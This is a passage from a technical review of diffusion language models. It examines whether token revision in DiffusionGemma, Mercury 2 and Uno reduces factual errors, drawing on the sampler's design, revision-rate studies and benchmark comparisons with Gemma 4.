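Parallel decoding also damages grammar in text-only models. These models probably also form wrong answers early, as TraceDet's Philadelphia example suggests. Dream-VL's low hallucination rate does not extend to the text-only Dream, which hallucinated more than Qwen2.5 on the questions it answered.

The repairs depend much more on having a source to check against. When a model captions a picture, the picture stays in the input at every step, so if the caption mentions a dog that isn't there, a second prediction can draw on the picture. If a model writes from memory that Marie Curie was born in Paris, nothing in its input contradicts the claim. VIGOR's test can't be applied directly in that case because there is no source to remove. It could be adapted to summaries or to answers based on retrieved documents by running the network with and without the document.

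ReDiff also had the picture to check against, so similar training would probably do less for facts that appear nowhere in the prompt.

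## Released systems and what their makers report

On 10 June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion model that can replace its own tokens while it writes. Google DeepMind made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active per token. In the launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) list "intelligent self-correction" among its features, but they don't claim that this makes the model's statements more factual. They write that its overall output quality is lower than Gemma 4's, and they recommend Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

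### The DiffusionGemma sampler

DiffusionGemma uses uniform noise, so it starts from random tokens instead of masks. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model writes each block of 256 tokens, called a canvas.

1. The program fills the canvas with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
2. The network reads the prompt, the earlier canvases, the current canvas and a summary of its own previous predictions. It outputs probabilities for every position, including those where the program has already accepted a token.
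3. The program sharpens these probabilities and samples a candidate token at every position.
4. It ranks the positions by entropy and accepts candidates, most certain first, until they use up an entropy budget of 0.1.
5. It puts a fresh random token in every other position, even if it had accepted a token there earlier.
6. It returns to the second operation with the updated canvas. It stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the likeliest tokens have not changed since the previous step, or after 48 steps. The likeliest tokens become the final text.
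7. The network processes the finished canvas once more and stores it as context for the next one. The program never changes it again.

A canvas takes about 12 steps on average.

If $H_j$ is the entropy of the position ranked $j$, the program accepts the first $k$ positions, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} H_j \le 0.1$$

Suppose four positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.90. The program accepts the first three, because the first two entropies add up to 0.05, which is within the budget. It rejects the fourth, because the first three add up to 0.13, which is over the budget. Each sum leaves out the position being tested, so the program always accepts at least one token.

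This rule limits the errors that come from sampling several tokens independently. The joint entropy of the accepted tokens is at least the largest single-token entropy, so their total correlation cannot exceed the sum of the other tokens' entropies, which the rule keeps at or below 0.1.

The budget doesn't limit confident mistakes. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% and "Warsaw" 0.1%, the entropy is about 0.008, and the program will probably accept "Paris" early, even if the correct answer is "Warsaw".

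The published algorithm has no probability threshold for individual tokens, although Google's introduction to the method describes one. An accepted token disappears either because the network becomes confident in a different one, which replaces it, or because the prediction at that position becomes too uncertain to fit the budget.

### Errors within reach of revision

DiffusionGemma writes a response in blocks of about 250 tokens, called canvases, and can change a token only until its canvas is finished. After that, it can correct an error only by writing a correction later in the response, as an autoregressive model would. In benchmark runs where the model wrote out its reasoning, responses averaged about 4,000 tokens, or 16 canvases, so only about 6% of a response could be changed at any moment.

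Within a canvas, later text can influence an earlier answer. Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to solve $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$ and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then corrected itself to −25 after working through the calculation. DiffusionGemma's leading guess changed from −1 to −15 to −25 over five steps, so its finished response contained only the right answer.

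Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe a similar case. They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, again with the answer first. The leading guess was 9 at step 4 and 8 by step 7, after the model had filled in the square roots of the endpoints. (Nine would be correct if 400 itself counted.)

These questions resemble those in the snowballing experiments. But the published traces show the network's leading guesses, which the program may not have accepted yet. Some of these corrections could therefore be cases where the program had not yet committed to an answer. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about the answer until its reasoning has settled. They also saw the model lock in wrong answers early, often when a correction would have changed the number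 of tokens and shifted all the text after it.

The sampler can accept obvious errors such as repetition. Before its final training stage, the model often fell into loops of repeated tokens when limited to 48 steps. Its entropy then collapsed, which triggered the stopping rule and made the faulty text final. The released version still occasionally repeats words, as in "the the the".

### How often the model changes a token

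Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, compared the first token accepted at each position with the final one. On HumanEval+, DiffusionGemma changed 633 of 237,496 tokens (0.27%), and LLaDA2.1-mini changed 2.80%.

DiffusionGemma was also tested with a faster decoding method that starts each canvas before the previous one is finished. Of the tokens it accepted during this early start, 1.98% later changed. The model revised more when its first guesses were based on unfinished text, as expected if revision mainly corrects premature guesses.

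Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, counted how often the program withdrew an accepted token. It did so 4,524 times across 600 responses to a mixture of tasks, an average of 7.5 per response. The median was two, and 220 responses had no withdrawals. The count includes tokens that later returned unchanged, which Mann and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

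Revision can still matter at a low rate, because a single digit can decide whether an answer is right. But a low rate does mean that few statements change once the program has accepted their words. *Sumi* suggests a possible reason, based on another uniform-noise model whose accuracy did not change with extra passes. The model may be unable to improve an answer it has already committed.

### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

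DiffusionGemma's weights also work with Gemma 4's original left-to-right procedure, which cannot revise earlier text. The table gives the percentage scores Google DeepMind reported with written reasoning switched on.

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| MMMLU, knowledge in many languages | 81.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 |
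| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |

Gemma 4 scored higher than DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode on all 20 benchmarks in the full comparison. But DiffusionGemma was faster. It generated about 1,480 tokens per second for a single user, while Gemma 4 generated 303 with its own acceleration method.

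Google DeepMind changed several things at once, so the score gap between its diffusion model and Gemma 4 does not measure the effect of revision. Fine-tuning altered the weights, the sampler writes about 20 tokens per pass, and the last training stage rewarded good answers and pushed the model to finish in fewer steps. Responses also became shorter, averaging 4,001 tokens against Gemma 4's 7,207, which leaves less room for reasoning. Google DeepMind attributes the lower scores to the lack of diffusion pretraining, a short fine-tuning stage, the emphasis on speed, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4.

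DiffusionGemma can write by diffusion or left to right with the same weights, so differences in weights don't affect a comparison of the two modes. The left-to-right mode scored higher on 19 of the 20 benchmarks, even though the last training stage optimised text that the model had written by diffusion. The diffusion mode scored 0.2 points higher on the other benchmark, IFEval.

The comparison also shows how much of the loss relative to Gemma 4 came with the new weights and how much came from writing by diffusion. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, 3.8 of the 5.0 points lost were also lost in the left-to-right mode, so they came with the new weights. On AIME, 15.1 of the 19.2 points were lost only when the model wrote by diffusion.

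Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of parallel writing. Revision could be repairing some errors while parallel writing adds more. A direct test would prevent the program from changing accepted tokens while keeping the weights and the number of tokens per step the same. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* contains no such test, but it does vary the maximum number of steps. Scores rise steadily up to 48 steps and gain little after that. Extra steps let the program accept fewer tokens at a time and also give it more chances to revise, so this result doesn't separate the two effects either.

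Mann and colleagues varied the entropy budget instead, from 0.001 to 10. Average accuracy on their seven benchmarks other than AIME, which has only 30 problems, stayed between 85.7% and 86.3% for budgets up to 1 and fell to 84.1% at 10. The budget affects both how many tokens the program accepts together and how easily an accepted token keeps its place, so this test has the same limitation.

### Evidence on factual recall

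None of Google DeepMind's 20 benchmarks measures hallucination. MMLU-Pro comes closest to testing factual knowledge, but it lists the possible answers.

In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested DiffusionGemma on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions, and it answered 17.7% correctly. Accuracy alone does not separate wrong answers from refusals, so this figure does not give a hallucination rate. They report no score for Gemma 4, so the result also cannot show how the conversion to diffusion affected factual recall.

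Asaria and colleagues compared Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma on about 30 short factual questions. Gemma 4 answered 96.7% correctly, and DiffusionGemma between 93% and 96%. That difference is roughly one answer, so it is weak evidence about which model is more accurate.

Their analysis of entropy is more relevant to revision, because the sampler uses entropy to choose which tokens to revise. On GSM8K, responses with lower entropy were more often right (AUROC 0.749). On factual questions, entropy predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.471). If that holds more widely, the sampler has little basis for revising false names and dates while leaving true ones alone. The factual result rests on only nine wrong answers from 20 questions, each asked five times, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

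### The Sudoku demonstration

Google's main demonstration of self-correction is Sudoku. *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* explains that the sampler replaces digits with random ones when its confidence drops. The released model solved none of the test puzzles and used an average of 41 steps on each. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a small set of additional weights on Sudoku, which raised accuracy to 84.4% and cut the average to 11 steps.

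The sampler could already change tokens before fine-tuning, so that ability alone was not enough to solve a puzzle. The improvement came from training the network to predict the right digits. Google DeepMind's results include no autoregressive model fine-tuned on the same puzzles, so they don't show how much of the final accuracy depends on diffusion.

As in the earlier Sudoku experiments, the puzzle favours revision because a wrong digit conflicts with the rest of the grid, whereas a false birthplace breaks no comparable rule.

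Google DeepMind's other fine-tuning example, PubMedQA, is closer to factual work. The model reads the abstract of a medical paper and answers a question about it with "yes", "no" or "maybe" and an explanation. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.6%, but the explanations overlapped much more with the reference texts afterward. Because the abstract is in the prompt, the task tests how well the model uses a source, not how well it recalls facts. This example also has no score for Gemma 4.

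### Mercury 2

Inception Labs sells its Mercury models as a service and has not released their weights. In *The Next Step for dLLMs*, Ermon describes the first Mercury, from February 2025, as up to ten times faster than other language models. Mercury 2 followed in February 2026 and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Inception compares Mercury 2 to an editor who revises a whole draft at once, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page, *Mercury-2*, attributes the model's speed of about 1,000 tokens per second to "parallel refinement". Unlike a human editor, the model cannot look up a birthplace by running another pass of the same network.

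Because the model is closed, outsiders cannot count how often it changes a committed token or run it with revision switched off. It also has no published autoregressive counterpart. On MMLU-Pro, Google DeepMind measured 77.6% for Mercury 2 at its high reasoning setting, the same score as DiffusionGemma. Sahoo and colleagues cite 20% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis. These scores measure what the model can answer, so they don't support Ermon's earlier claim that diffusion models correct their hallucinations.

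In Google DeepMind's speed tests, Mercury 2 also got stuck in a loop while reasoning in a few responses, mainly to programming problems, and reached the limit of 50,000 tokens without giving an answer.

### Uno

Uno, which Sahoo and colleagues released in September 2026, uses diffusion only to generate text faster. Each layer has ordinary autoregressive weights and a small set of diffusion weights. The researchers train the autoregressive weights first, then freeze them and train the diffusion weights to imitate the autoregressive output.

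To write text, the diffusion weights help to draft a short block of tokens in one pass. The autoregressive weights then check the draft from left to right in a second pass. If the draft gives a token $x$ the probability $q(x)$ and the autoregressive model gives it $p(x)$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement in proportion to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. The total probability of writing $x$ is then

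$$\min\big(p(x), q(x)\big) + \max\big(0,\, p(x) - q(x)\big) = p(x)$$

Suppose the draft gives "Paris" 60% and "Warsaw" 40%, while the autoregressive model gives them 30% and 70%. Uno accepts half of the drafts that contain "Paris", which leaves "Paris" at 30%. It changes the other half to "Warsaw", raising its share from 40% to 70%. If the autoregressive model had given "Paris" the higher probability, Uno would have matched that just as exactly.

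Uno should therefore hallucinate at the same rate as its autoregressive model under the same sampling settings. It can discard drafted tokens before committing them, but it never returns to a token that has passed the check. The 8-billion-parameter version ran about 2.2 times as fast as its base model for a single request and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same design to another family of models, and again the autoregressive weights alone determine the distribution of the text.

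Uno was less accurate than DiffusionGemma on AA-Omniscience (14.3% versus 17.7%) but did far better on tests of programming and tool use. The two models differ in size and training data, so these results are not evidence for or against diffusion.

Sahoo and colleagues also suggest that Uno could run its diffusion weights for many more steps than there are tokens in the block. If the drafts became better than the autoregressive model's own text, the check would keep the output from improving, so the program should switch it off. Without the check, Uno would no longer be guaranteed to match its base model, and its hallucination rate could rise or fall. Sahoo and colleagues leave a systematic study of this mode to future work.
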